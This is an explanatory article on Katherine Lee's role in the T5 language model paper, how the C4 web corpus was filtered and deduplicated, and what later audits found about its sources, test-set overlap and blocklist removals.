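# Katherine Lee, the T5 language model and the C4 training corpus

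## The T5 paper and Lee's part in it

Katherine Lee is a machine learning researcher who studies how language models come to reproduce their training text, and what that means for privacy and copyright. According to her website, she worked at Google Brain from 2017 to 2023 and at Google DeepMind from 2023 to 2025, and is now at OpenAI. She also runs the GenLaw Center, which works on generative AI and the law. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), which she wrote with Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, presents a method that takes less computation to estimate how likely a model is to repeat a passage almost word for word.

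In 2019 Lee and eight colleagues at Google introduced T5, the Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer, a family of language models. With it they released C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, the web text they used to train T5. C4 holds about 750 gigabytes of English text, which the team filtered from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The journal version of their paper is Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2020), *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*.

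### How T5 works

A language model takes in text and predicts text. It works with tokens, which are words or parts of words, and T5 has a vocabulary of 32,000 of them. The model stores what it learns in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model learns from a large body of unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a particular task, such as answering questions. To measure how much pretraining contributes, Raffel and colleagues also trained a model without it. That model scored 66.22 on GLUE, an average over a collection of English language-understanding tests, compared with 83.28 for the pretrained model. On English-to-French translation, the two scored almost the same (39.77 without pretraining and 39.82 with it), because that task has enough labelled examples for the model to learn it from scratch.

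T5 is a Transformer, a neural network built around self-attention. Self-attention replaces each element of a sequence with a weighted average of the elements in it. The output at position i is the sum over j of w(i,j) times x(j), where the network computes the weights w from the text. Setting w(i,j) to zero prevents the token at position j from influencing the output at position i. T5 has two stacks of layers, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the input, and each token in it can draw on the tokens before and after it. The decoder writes the output one token at a time, drawing on the encoder's result and the tokens it has already written, with the weights on later positions set to zero. Models in the GPT line have only a decoder.

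The "text-to-text" in T5's full name means that the model takes in text and writes text for every task. BERT, an influential Google model from 2018, has only an encoder and gives one prediction per token or per input, so it can classify a sentence but can't translate one. To get a translation from T5, the user enters "translate English to German: That is good." and the model should write "Das ist gut." The words before the colon tell the model which task to do, and the authors found that their exact wording mattered little.

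Classification works the same way. Given the premise "I hate pigeons" and a second sentence about feelings of animosity towards pigeons, the model has to write the word "entailment", meaning that the first sentence implies the second. In principle it could write an unrelated word such as "hamburger", which the researchers would have marked as wrong, but they never saw this happen. They also adapted a task that asks for a similarity score between 1 and 5, by rounding the scores to the nearest 0.2 and having the model write out the digits, so that 2.57 became "2.6".

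T5 takes text as input and produces text as output for every task, so all the tasks can share one model, one training objective and one procedure for producing output. Besides being convenient, this format was useful for research because Lee and her coauthors could change one part of the setup and see how it affected translation, summarization and question answering.

T5 is pretrained by filling gaps in text, which requires no labels. The paper's example is the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week." Suppose "for", "inviting" and "last" are randomly chosen for removal. One placeholder token, X, replaces both "for" and "inviting" because they are adjacent, and another, Y, replaces "last". The encoder receives "Thank you X me to your party Y week." The decoder must then produce "X for inviting Y last Z", where Z marks the end. It doesn't have to reproduce the rest of the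 sentence, which saves computation.

The first version chose independently whether to remove each token. The final version, span corruption, deliberately removes runs of neighbouring tokens. In a 500-token sequence, removing 15% of the tokens in 25 runs takes out 75 tokens (500 × 0.15), an average of 3 per run (75 / 25). The input shrinks to 450 tokens (500, less 75, plus 25 placeholders), and the target is 101 tokens long (75, plus 25 placeholders and an end marker). Independent choices would scatter the same 75 tokens over roughly 64 runs, giving an input of about 489 tokens and a target of about 140. Span corruption's shorter sequences make training faster. The gain in quality was real but small, with a score of 72.53 against 71.36 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE.

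### What the comparison found

Gap-filling, Transformers and pretraining all existed before T5. Raffel and colleagues wanted to know which of the many recent methods worked, and said explicitly that they were not trying to propose new ones. Most of their paper is a long controlled comparison.

For the T5 paper, Lee and her co-authors started with a baseline model of about 220 million parameters, which they pretrained on about 34 billion tokens of C4 and then fine-tuned on each task. They then varied the architecture, the pretraining exercise, the dataset, the fine-tuning method and the use of extra computing power, one at a time. To measure how much scores vary by chance, they trained the baseline ten times and found a standard deviation of 0.235 points on GLUE. Repeating every other experiment ten times would have taken too much computing power, so they assumed the same spread throughout.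 They acknowledge that changing one thing at a time will miss any pretraining exercise that works best only in a larger model.

The encoder-decoder was clearly the best architecture, at least in this setting, scoring 83.28 on GLUE. A decoder-only model trained on the same gap-filling task scored 74.70, or 81.82 if each input token could draw on those both before and after it. The encoder-decoder had twice as many parameters as the decoder-only models but used about the same amount of computation, and it still scored 82.81 when its two halves shared one set of parameters.

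The final T5 models combined the study's best choices with increased model size and much more pretraining. They came in five sizes, of roughly 60 million, 220 million, 770 million, 2.8 billion and 11 billion parameters. Each was pretrained on about 1 trillion tokens, about 32 times as many as the baseline. The largest T5 averaged 88.9 on SuperGLUE, compared with the best score of 84.6 as of October 2019 and the human score of 89.8. T5 set new records on 18 of the study's 24 tasks.

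"Nearly human" needs some qualification, even for 2019. T5 beat people by a wide margin on two reading-comprehension tests, so the authors suspected that the scoring favoured machine-made answers. On two other SuperGLUE tests, where people score 100%, it scored 94.8% and 93.8%. It set no records in translation, and the authors thought English-only pretraining might be part of the reason.

The T5 paper's last experiment compared three models of the same size to measure how much of T5's performance came from its design and how much from scale. The first and second models differed only in the amount of pretraining. The second and third had the same amount of pretraining but different designs.

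| Model | Pretraining tokens | GLUE | SuperGLUE | Question answering (SQuAD) | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34 billion | 83.28 | 71.36 | 80.88 | 19.24 |
| Baseline, trained longer | 1 trillion | 84.80 | 73.90 | 83.01 | 19.62 |
| T5-Base | 1 trillion | 85.97 | 75.64 | 85.44 | 20.90 |

On GLUE, longer training added 1.52 points and the design changes added another 1.17. On question answering and summarization, the design changes added more than the extra training did. The comparison was therefore useful, but it can't show which change produced the gains, because the design changes combined span corruption with mixing labelled tasks into pretraining and fine-tuning on the tests within GLUE and SuperGLUE one by one.

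The table also leaves out the biggest factor, model size. On the official SuperGLUE test, T5-Base scored 76.2 and the 11-billion-parameter version scored 88.9. The T5 paper calls the increase to 11 billion parameters the most important ingredient in its best results.

The field has since moved to decoder-only models. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two designs at up to about 8 billion parameters. It found that decoder-only models make better use of computing power in pretraining, while encoder-decoders match or beat them after fine-tuning on instructions and need less computing power to run. Google still releases small encoder-decoder models, and *T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025) describes some made by converting a pretrained decoder-only model.

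### Who did what

The T5 paper has nine authors. An asterisk marks the first four, Colin Raffel, Noam Shazeer, Adam Roberts and Lee, as equal contributors, and Raffel's CV puts asterisks by the same four names. The other five are Sharan Narang, Michael Matena, Yanqi Zhou, Wei Li and Peter Liu. An appendix to the paper describes what each person did.

Raffel set the scope of the project, wrote the paper and contributed a large part of the code. He also ran the whole one-at-a-time comparison in Sections 3.1 to 3.6, including the tests of C4 against other datasets. Shazeer supplied many of the ideas, including the text-to-text format and the pretraining exercises. He wrote the basic Transformer code and ran the final large-scale experiments in Section 3.7.

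Roberts oversaw the engineering, created C4, and built the pipeline that fed data to the models. Liu prototyped an early version of the pretraining dataset and fixed problems with the question-answering and summarization tasks.

According to her entry, Lee coordinated experiments, wrote and updated documentation, ran experiments to help design the baseline, and contributed to many parts of the codebase.

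Of the others, Narang contributed datasets and preliminary experiments and co-led the public release of the code. Matena took charge of a group of pronoun-resolution tests, added many of the other datasets, improved the infrastructure and ran some preliminary experiments. Zhou, like Lee, helped decide on the baseline, and worked on the final fine-tuning with Li, who also improved some of the data-preparation code. According to the appendix, all nine helped set the scope and direction of the research.

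The baseline is probably the most important item in Lee's entry. Nearly every result in the comparison is measured against that one model, so a badly chosen baseline would have undermined most of the paper. She shared that work with at least Zhou, and the appendix doesn't say which decisions were hers.

"Documentation" probably means notes on the software and experiments, since the word has no object in the appendix and appears among duties related to experiments and code. What later researchers found in C4 might lead readers to take it as a description of the corpus and its contents, but nothing in the appendix supports that reading.

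The asterisk shows that the authors wanted the four to share the main credit. It doesn't mean that they did the same things or put in the same hours, or that any of them can claim another's part. Lee is an equal contributor to the paper that introduced C4, even though Roberts created the corpus. The paper doesn't explain the order of the four names, which isn't alphabetical.

Lee's own description is consistent with this, but much shorter. The biography she provides for talks has a long passage on her research into copyright and privacy, then a single clause saying that she "has developed large language models (T5)". "Developed" is loose enough to fit any of the nine authors. An earlier speaker page, Silicon Flatirons' *Katherine Lee*, dates from her time as a PhD candidate at Cornell and mentions the copyright and privacy work but not T5. She doesn't claim to have made C4 in either biography.

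## How C4 was built and tested

Raffel and colleagues wanted to measure how the quality, character and size of the pretraining text affect a model, so they needed a lot of text and some control over what went into it. Common Crawl produces about 20 terabytes of extracted text a month, but most of it is menus, error messages, gibberish and text repeated from other pages rather than natural language. Other groups had already cleaned parts of Common Crawl, but their datasets had been through fewer filters, weren't public, or covered only one kind of text, such as news or Creative Commons pages. Research groups at the time often didn't release their pretraining text, which made it hard to compare datasets. The T5 team released C4, which Adam Roberts created, along with the variants they tested.

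### The filters

C4's filters are mostly crude rules of thumb, inspired by earlier work on Common Crawl. Some delete any line that doesn't end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark, which removes most menus and headings. Others delete lines with fewer than three words. Lines containing the word "Javascript" are also deleted, because many pages warn visitors to switch Javascript on.

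Other rules removed whole pages. The team discarded any page that had fewer than five sentences, contained "lorem ipsum" (the dummy Latin that designers use to fill a layout), or contained a curly bracket, which is common in programming languages and rare in prose. They also discarded any page containing a word from a public blocklist of "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". Because most of T5's test tasks were in English, they kept only pages to which a program called langdetect gave at least a 0.99 probability of being English. Finally, where the same three sentences in a row occurred more than once in the dataset, they kept only one copy.

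That is the published description. The code that Google released in TensorFlow Datasets, its library of ready-made datasets, is more exact and differs in places. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, kept a copy of release 2.3.0, and most of it is visible among the deleted lines in Hugging Face's *Update files from the datasets library (from 1.9.0)*. The main script, also on Hugging Face, runs the steps in this order:

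1. Drop any page longer than 190,000 characters.
2. Tidy the web addresses, removing prefixes and tracking tags, and keep one page per address.
3. Go through each page line by line and apply the rules about punctuation, length and forbidden text.
4. Delete repeated lines.
5. Run the language detector, which comes last because cleaning can change a page's main language.

The code also has some rules that the published list leaves out. It deletes lines that end in an ellipsis, contain phrases such as "privacy policy" or "uses cookies", or contain an extremely long word. A Dutch adaptation of the code on Hugging Face sets the word limit at 1,000 characters. The original code also removes Wikipedia-style marks such as "[2]" and "[edit]".

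Suppose a baking site has a page with these eleven lines:

| Line | Result of the line-by-line step |
|---|---|
| Home – Recipes – Contact | Out: no end mark |
| Keeping a sourdough starter alive | Out: no end mark |
| Please enable Javascript to see comments. | Out: contains "Javascript" |
| A starter is flour and water with wild yeast living in it. In the fridge it needs feeding about once a week. | Stays: two sentences |
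| 50 g flour, 50 g water | Out: no end mark |
| Throw away half and stir in fresh flour and water. Leave the jar out until the mixture bubbles.[2] | Stays without the "[2]": two sentences |
| Easy, right? | Out: only two words |
| Grey liquid on top is harmless. Pour it off and feed the jar as usual. | Stays: two sentences |
| Read the full guide... | Out: ends in an ellipsis |
| This site uses cookies. | Out: cookie notice |
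| Sign up for our newsletter and never miss a recipe. | Stays for now: one sentence |

Seven sentences are left, so the page passes the five-sentence test. The newsletter line is probably on every page of the site, and the next step deletes it from all but one. If this page loses it, six sentences remain, which is still enough. The page is clearly in English, so it enters C4 as three short paragraphs of advice, without its title and, more importantly, without the quantities. If the post had been one paragraph shorter, only four sentences would have remained and the page would not have entered C4.

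The code discards an entire beginner's tutorial on the C programming language, however good, if it contains a sentence such as "The body of a function starts with { and ends with }." That sentence ends in a full stop, so the code keeps it and then finds the curly brackets. A line from a program listing, such as "int main() {", doesn't have this effect because it has no end mark, and the code deletes it before looking for brackets. A tutorial can therefore survive without its listings, as long as none of its sentences contains a curly bracket. A Javascript tutorial can survive too, but it loses every line that contains the word "Javascript".

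The order of the tests affects the blocklist in the same way. According to the published description, a listed word anywhere on a page removes the page, but the released code ignores listed words in menus and headings because it has already removed those lines. The code's search pattern also requires a non-letter character before the word, so it seems to miss a listed word at the start of a line. The Dutch adaptation uses a pattern that covers the start of the text.

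The straight quotation mark is the only one on the punctuation rule's list of end marks in the code, so a story that uses curly quotation marks would lose every line that ends in speech.

### What counted as a repeat

Two published accounts describe C4's original deduplication step. Raffel and colleagues described a search for repeated three-sentence spans. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues wrote that the step hashed each paragraph and removed paragraphs whose hashes matched. A hash is a short value computed from a text. Identical texts have identical hashes, so comparing hashes is a quick way to find exact repeats.

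The released code compares whole lines. It trims the spaces from both ends of a line, converts it to lower case, hashes it and lists every page on which that hash occurs. If the line occurs on several pages, the code keeps it on one and deletes it from the others. It picks the page by hashing the web addresses, so the choice is arbitrary but the same every time. It then deletes any repeats within a single page and checks again that the page has five sentences.

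In text extracted from the web, a line is often a paragraph, so Lee and colleagues' description fits release 2.3.0 better than the T5 paper's does. But the T5 paper's description may well have been accurate when it was written. The note for release 2.3.0, "Deduplicate lines within a page", describes a change from some earlier version. One comment in the code still refers to a "max_window_size" measured in sentences, a setting that the function below it no longer has, and another describes the step as removing "duplicate spans of sentences". Most likely an earlier version compared short runs of sentences, and somebody later simplified it. The code alone doesn't show which version produced the text that T5 was trained on.

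Comparing lines catches different duplicates from comparing three-sentence spans. If every page of a shop's website has the line "Order before noon for delivery tomorrow.", comparing lines removes the extra copies, but comparing spans misses them unless the neighbouring sentences are repeated too. Comparing spans finds three sentences shared by two long paragraphs that differ elsewhere, which comparing lines would miss. Both methods need an almost letter-for-letter match, and Lee's 2021 research studied the near-duplicates that got through.

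Lee and colleagues also put the steps in a different order, with deduplication before the removal of placeholder text, code and prohibited words. This could matter a little, because the one surviving copy of a paragraph may be on a page that the blocklist then removes, so the paragraph disappears from the corpus. Release 2.3.0 makes that less likely by cleaning the pages first, though the surviving copy can still be on a page that later fails the five-sentence or language test.

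### C4 against other datasets

To test whether the filtering helped, Raffel and colleagues pretrained their baseline model on six datasets. Every run used the usual 34 billion tokens, regardless of the dataset's size. The comparison therefore mostly reflects the kind of text, and the 6.1 terabytes of unfiltered text had no advantage from its size.

| Dataset | Size | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD | Summarization | German | French | Romanian |
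|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 745 GB | 83.28 | 71.36 | 80.88 | 19.24 | 26.98 | 39.82 | 27.65 |
| C4 without filtering | 6.1 TB | 81.46 | 68.04 | 78.78 | 19.14 | 26.55 | 39.34 | 27.21 |
| News sites | 35 GB | 83.83 | 72.38 | 80.39 | 19.23 | 26.75 | 39.90 | 27.48 |
| Pages shared on Reddit | 17 GB | 84.03 | 71.40 | 81.42 | 19.31 | 26.80 | 39.74 | 27.59 |
| Wikipedia | 16 GB | 81.85 | 68.01 | 81.29 | 19.31 | 26.94 | 39.69 | 27.67 |
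| Wikipedia and books | 20 GB | 83.65 | 73.24 | 82.08 | 19.28 | 26.77 | 39.63 | 27.57 |

The last three columns are translation from English. C4 beat the unfiltered text in all seven columns, by 3.32 points on SuperGLUE but only 0.10 on summarization. The GLUE gap of 1.82 points is nearly eight times the baseline's standard deviation, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper reports that unfiltered text did worst on every task, which is true except on SuperGLUE, where a model trained only on Wikipedia scored 0.03 points lower.

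The comparison can't show which filter improved the scores, because the unfiltered version kept the language detector and dropped all the other rules at once. In the released code, a single setting turns off the blocklist, the punctuation rules and the removal of repeated lines. The blocklist might have helped, done nothing or done some harm that the other filters outweighed, and the scores could be the same in each case. Testing it would take a corpus made without the blocklist but with every other filter, which the research institute AllenAI later prepared.

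Filtering seems likely to help most on raw web text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested two other filters on noisy and clean datasets. One removed duplicates, and the other used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The filters helped mainly on the noisy data.

Compared with smaller, more selective datasets, C4 had the best score in only one of the seven columns, translation into German, where it beat Wikipedia by 0.04. Its largest deficit was on SuperGLUE, where it scored 71.36 and a combination of Wikipedia and books scored 73.24.

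Most of that gap comes from one test. MultiRC, part of SuperGLUE, consists of questions about short passages, and fiction is the largest source of those passages. With the book collection, which is made up of ebooks, the model's exact-match score on MultiRC, the share of questions on which it got every answer option right, rose from 25.78 to 50.93. Exact match is one of MultiRC's two scores, and SuperGLUE averages eight tasks, so exact match makes up a sixteenth of the SuperGLUE score. The 25.15-point rise therefore accounts for about 1.6 points of the 1.88-point gap.

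Pretraining on news also raised the exact-match score on ReCoRD, a reading test built from news articles, from 68.16 to 73.72. Pretraining on Wikipedia helped with SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia. Raffel and colleagues called this unsurprising, but also unsatisfying for anyone who wants one model that can adapt to any kind of text. A matching corpus can work better than C4 if a team knows what kind of text its model will process, so C4 is for teams that don't know this in advance.

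Selective datasets are also small. To imitate WebText, the dataset behind GPT-2, the T5 team kept only pages that Reddit users had shared and rated well. One month of Common Crawl gave them about 2 gigabytes, so they used twelve months to get 17 gigabytes, about a fortieth of C4. The small size did no harm in this experiment, because training covered only 34 billion tokens, about eight times the size of the smallest dataset. A much longer training run would repeat the same pages many times.

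### Repeating the data

Raffel and colleagues tested the effect of repeating data during pretraining. They kept the amount of pretraining fixed at 2^35 tokens, about 34 billion, and used progressively smaller pieces of C4. A model trained on a piece of 2^29 tokens, for instance, read it 64 times.

| Distinct text | Times repeated | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | Not repeated | 83.28 | 71.36 | 80.88 | 39.82 |
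| 537 million tokens | 64 | 82.87 | 72.03 | 80.97 | 39.74 |
| 134 million tokens | 256 | 82.62 | 69.97 | 79.78 | 39.71 |
| 34 million tokens | 1,024 | 79.55 | 64.76 | 76.27 | 39.56 |
| 8 million tokens | 4,096 | 76.34 | 59.29 | 70.92 | 38.84 |

Repeating the data 64 times did hardly any damage. The SuperGLUE score rose slightly and the GLUE score fell slightly, but neither change is a good reason to prefer repeated text. At 4,096 repeats, the SuperGLUE score had fallen by 12 points. Still, pretraining on 8 million tokens repeated thousands of times gave a much better GLUE score than no pretraining (76.34 against 66.22), though a slightly worse score on French translation.

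One reason T5 tolerated so much repetition may be that it was trained to fill in random gaps in the text. When a paragraph was repeated, the model usually had to fill in different words.

The researchers suspected that the models trained on little text had begun to memorize it. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the missing words in its training text. As the datasets shrank, this loss fell, but scores on the actual tasks got worse. Memorizing particular passages would produce this pattern, whereas getting better at language in general should have improved the task scores too.

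That is good evidence of overfitting, meaning that a model fits its training text at the expense of other text. It is only indirect evidence of memorization, because nobody asked the models to reproduce a passage. Raffel and colleagues wrote only that the losses "may suggest" some memorization. They also warned that larger models might be more prone to the problem, but they couldn't check this because they used a single model size in this experiment.

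The full-size T5 models probably trained on C4 more than once. Lee and colleagues put C4 at 360 million documents averaging 486 tokens each, or about 175 billion tokens. T5's final models trained on about 1 trillion tokens, equivalent to nearly six passes, or somewhat fewer once the labelled tasks in the mix are excluded. This estimate is rough because the two counts use different tokenizers, but it is consistent with Lee and colleagues' description of T5 as a model trained for just a few passes over its data.

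Six passes over the same text turn out to do little harm. Muennighoff and colleagues, a group that includes Raffel, trained more than 400 decoder-only models, like GPT-2, on subsets of C4. The models had between 10 million and about 9 billion parameters. The group judged them mainly by their loss on text held back from training, which avoids the ambiguity of the training loss. Two models of 8.7 billion parameters trained for the same length of time, one on 178 billion distinct tokens and the other on 44 billion tokens read four times. The model trained on repeated text finished with a loss only 0.5% higher.

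From runs like these they fitted a formula for how much fresh text a repeated dataset is worth:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated from the experiments at about 15. With four passes, R is 3 and D′ is about 3.7 times U, so little is lost. D′ is about 5.3 times U with six passes and about 10.5 times U with sixteen, after which returns diminish quickly. D′ never exceeds 16 times U, however long training continues.

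By this formula, the 64 repeats in the T5 experiment would have been equivalent to about 16 passes of fresh text, or roughly 8.5 billion tokens instead of 34 billion, yet T5's scores barely changed. The two results don't contradict each other, because the formula is based on a different kind of model and a different measure. Fine-tuning on labelled examples may also have hidden some of the harm from repetition. Repetition certainly harmed the decoder-only models more. Some that trained for 44 passes got worse partway through, which the formula doesn't account for.

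Both experiments also compare training on repeated text with training on fresh text. For many languages there is no more text, so the only alternative to repeating it is to stop training. With only 100 million distinct tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues could cut the loss by more than half, compared with a single pass by a model of the standard size, if they used a larger model and made many passes. The best results came at around 20 to 60 times the usual number of both parameters and passes, which took about 7,000 times as much computation. They found it better to put most of the extra computation into more passes than into a bigger model. With 25 billion distinct tokens, a model trained for more passes reached a lower loss than one of the size the usual rule recommends, despite having 27% fewer parameters. They also tried supplementing a small corpus with program code, which C4's curly-bracket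 rule is meant to remove. Adding Python was equivalent to having twice as much text, even when they tested the models only on natural language.

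## What audits of C4 found

The T5 team published C4's filtering rules but said little about the text that passed them. Google provided scripts for rebuilding the corpus rather than the corpus itself, and running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt C4 for *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) and released three versions for public download. Most of the group worked at the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) or the University of Washington.

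| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages with no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Every filter except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| C4 | 365 million | 156 billion |

A document here is the text of one web page. The audit's introduction says that C4's text came from 365 million "domains" (websites), but that is the number of pages. According to later counts, the text came from about 16 million domains.

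In their audit of C4, Dodge and colleagues documented where the text came from, what it contains and what the filters removed. They argued that anyone who builds a corpus from the web should do the same.

### Where the text came from

The website patents.google.com contributed the most tokens. Another patent site was in the top ten, and the top 25 included Wikipedia, several newspapers and some scientific publishers. US military sites contributed about 34 million tokens.

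Even the largest source was a tiny part of C4. The audit's table of patents adds up to about 90,700 documents, or one page in 4,000. Szu Yu Chen and Kevin Schaul describe the Washington Post's 2023 analysis of C4 in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources that make AI chatbots sound so smart*. AllenAI first gave the reporters a list of the 1,000 largest domains, but these held only 8% of the tokens, so the reporters asked for all 15.7 million domains. With data from the analytics firm Similarweb, they could sort about two-thirds of the sites into categories.

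The reporters also searched the text and got about 200 million hits for the copyright symbol and 72,000 for "swastika". Both figures are hard to interpret, because a work can be under copyright without carrying the symbol, and a page that mentions swastikas may be a history lesson. But the copyright figure shows that C4's builders collected a lot of text whose owners had asserted rights over it.

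Some of the patents were machine translations. Google translates foreign patents into English, and by the audit's figures about 9,600 of the 90,700 patents (10.6%) came from offices that require another language, such as those of Japan, China and South Korea. This is an upper limit on the machine-translated share, because many of these offices also accept translations supplied by the applicant. Some older patents had been scanned before they were translated, which adds misread words to the translation errors. C4's language filter can't catch these errors because the text is still recognisably English.

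To estimate which countries C4 represents, Dodge and colleagues looked up where 175,000 randomly chosen pages were hosted. The United States hosted 51.3% of them. India hosted 3.4% as many as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03% as many, though both have tens of millions of English speakers. Hosting is a poor guide to authorship, because a Nigerian newspaper may well rent space in an American data centre. The true imbalance is probably smaller, but how much smaller is unknown.

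### Test material and bias

Benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in training data, can make a model look better than it is. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for exact copies of test material, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. They checked three kinds of writing task: summarizing text, describing a table, and turning a diagram of a sentence's meaning back into a sentence. C4 contained between 1.87% and 24.88% of the target texts, the answers a model is supposed to produce. Both extremes came from a collection of Reddit posts, the lowest for its long summaries and the highest for its short ones. Short texts are more likely to have an exact match somewhere. For XSum, a set of one-sentence news summaries, the figure was 15.49%, or 1,756 of 11,334.

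They also checked GLUE, one of the benchmarks in the T5 paper. In one of its tests, the model decides whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question. C4 contained 53.6% of the sentences but only 1.8% of the questions. This matters less than a leaked summary, because the model sees the sentence without the correct answer. Labelled copies of many GLUE tests are easy to find on the code-sharing site GitHub, but the group found none even in the unfiltered crawl. They didn't measure how much the overlap raised any model's score.

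The researchers also looked for a source of bias. They gave 294,000 questions to UnifiedQA, a version of T5 fine-tuned for question answering. Each question compared people of two ethnicities and had no right answer. One asked whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was a bad driver. The model tended to favour "Jewish" and disfavour "Arab". The researchers then counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned either ethnicity. Positive words made up 73.2% of the total for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was 4.5 points in New York Times articles, and there was no gap in Al Jazeera articles.

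This is a correlation, and the paper states that it doesn't show a causal link. The evidence is also weak, because the paper compared only two groups, chosen partly because the model's answers about them were so lopsided. With two groups, the corpus would lean the same way as the model half the time by chance. UnifiedQA's fine-tuning data could also have contributed to the bias. A better test would be to train a second model on text without the gap and see whether the bias went away.

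### What the blocklist removed

The blocklist began as a way to keep offensive words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

According to the audit's table, the blocklist cut C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of 7.6%, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, a loss of 21%. The share of tokens lost was larger because the removed pages were longer, averaging about 1,400 tokens compared with about 430 for the pages that remained.

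Long pages are more likely to be removed because every extra word is another chance of a match. If one word in 10,000 were on the list and listed words were scattered at random, a 400-word page would have a 4% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9999^400), and a 4,000-word page would have a 33% chance. Real words aren't scattered at random, but longer pages are still more likely to contain a listed word. The filter removes both a short pornographic advert and a long court judgment that quotes one obscenity, but removing the judgment discards far more text.

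Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming or infant care. Some of the non-sexual clusters contained hate speech, but the list also removed a lot of text that its users had no reason to exclude.

The group also found that words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian" and "gay", were more strongly associated with removal than words for race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to catch, but the list also removed a good deal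 of ordinary writing about gay people.

The audit's most striking figures concern dialect:

| Dialect assigned by the classifier | Share of pages the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other English | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

These labels came from a model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets, using the tweets' locations and US census data on race and ethnicity. The model learned which words are common in tweets from places with particular populations, so its labels don't identify who wrote a page. Dodge and colleagues didn't try to guess authors' identities, which they considered infeasible and ethically questionable.

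Web pages are also longer and more formal than tweets. The model assigned 97.8% of C4 to White-aligned English and only 0.07% to African American English, which probably reflects the formality of web pages more than who writes them. An article by a Black journalist in standard newspaper English would most likely count as White-aligned. The audit's discussion goes beyond its measurements when it describes the removed documents as "associated with Black and Hispanic authors".

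The 42% figure may also be partly circular. The blocklist includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. If that word is common in the tweets used to train the model to recognize African American English, it could cause a page to be both labeled African American English and removed. This would raise the figure, but it wouldn't make the removals fairer.

The high rates also apply to few pages. If 0.07% of C4 is about 255,000 pages and the list removed 42% of the original number, it removed roughly 185,000 pages classed as African American English, out of 30 million removals. The estimate is rough because the four dialect rates imply an overall removal rate of about 6.3%, not the 7.6% in the audit's table. Removing these pages can still matter a great deal, because C4 had so few of them before filtering.

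The blocklist also affected T5's vocabulary. The team built the vocabulary from filtered text, so it has no token for "sex", and the tokenizer splits the word into "s" and "ex".

Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists on web text. They argued that whether a word is offensive depends on who says it and where, and that hateful text often contains no listed word at all. They also predicted that models trained on the filtered text would do poorly on writing by and about minorities, but they didn't test this.

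### Lee's work on choosing training data

Two years later, Lee took up the general problem in "The Devil is in the Training Data", a chapter of the explainer series *AI and Law* (Lee, Cooper and colleagues, 2023). The chapter argues that a dataset is the result of many choices by the people who build it. They choose the sources, the languages and the definition of a "good" page, usually without much evidence about how each choice will affect the model.

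Nobody can read every example in a corpus of this size, so curators have to rely on automatic filters, which themselves involve choices. In the chapter, one author describes spending days wondering why a model trained on Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, kept writing gibberish. The gibberish turned out to be chess notation, and the books contained 18 million characters of it.

The obvious way to check a choice about training data is to train one model with a certain kind of text and another without it, but this costs too much for the largest models. Lee and her coauthors don't accept the cost as an excuse. They write that training at such a scale is also a choice, and that developers could study a dataset for longer before using it.

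The chapter cites the AllenAI audit as evidence that C4's construction disproportionately removed text related to certain groups, and suggests "a more flexible and inclusive approach" to filtering. It doesn't say whether to give up blocklists. It notes that researchers disagree about whether to remove toxic text from training data or control the model's output instead.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 decoder-only models of 1.5 billion parameters each. Lee was a core contributor, and Roberts was also an author. The team started from C4 without its blocklist and from the Pile, a collection of 22 text sources, and removed duplicates from both. They then changed one thing at a time, such as the filter, the sources or the date of the text, and fine-tuned and tested each model in the same way.

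They scored toxicity with Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates text from 0 to 1 for insults, threats, obscenity and the like. They scored quality with a classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. They also tested C4's original blocklist. The table gives some of the results for C4 as percentage changes from the model trained on unfiltered text.

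| Filter | Text left | Question answering | Recognizing toxic text | Producing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 78.6% | Not given | −1.8 | −25.6 |
| Remove toxicity above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.2 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Remove toxicity above 0.5 | 75.8% | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Remove toxicity above 0.3 | 60.8% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| Remove the least toxic text | 92.2% | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
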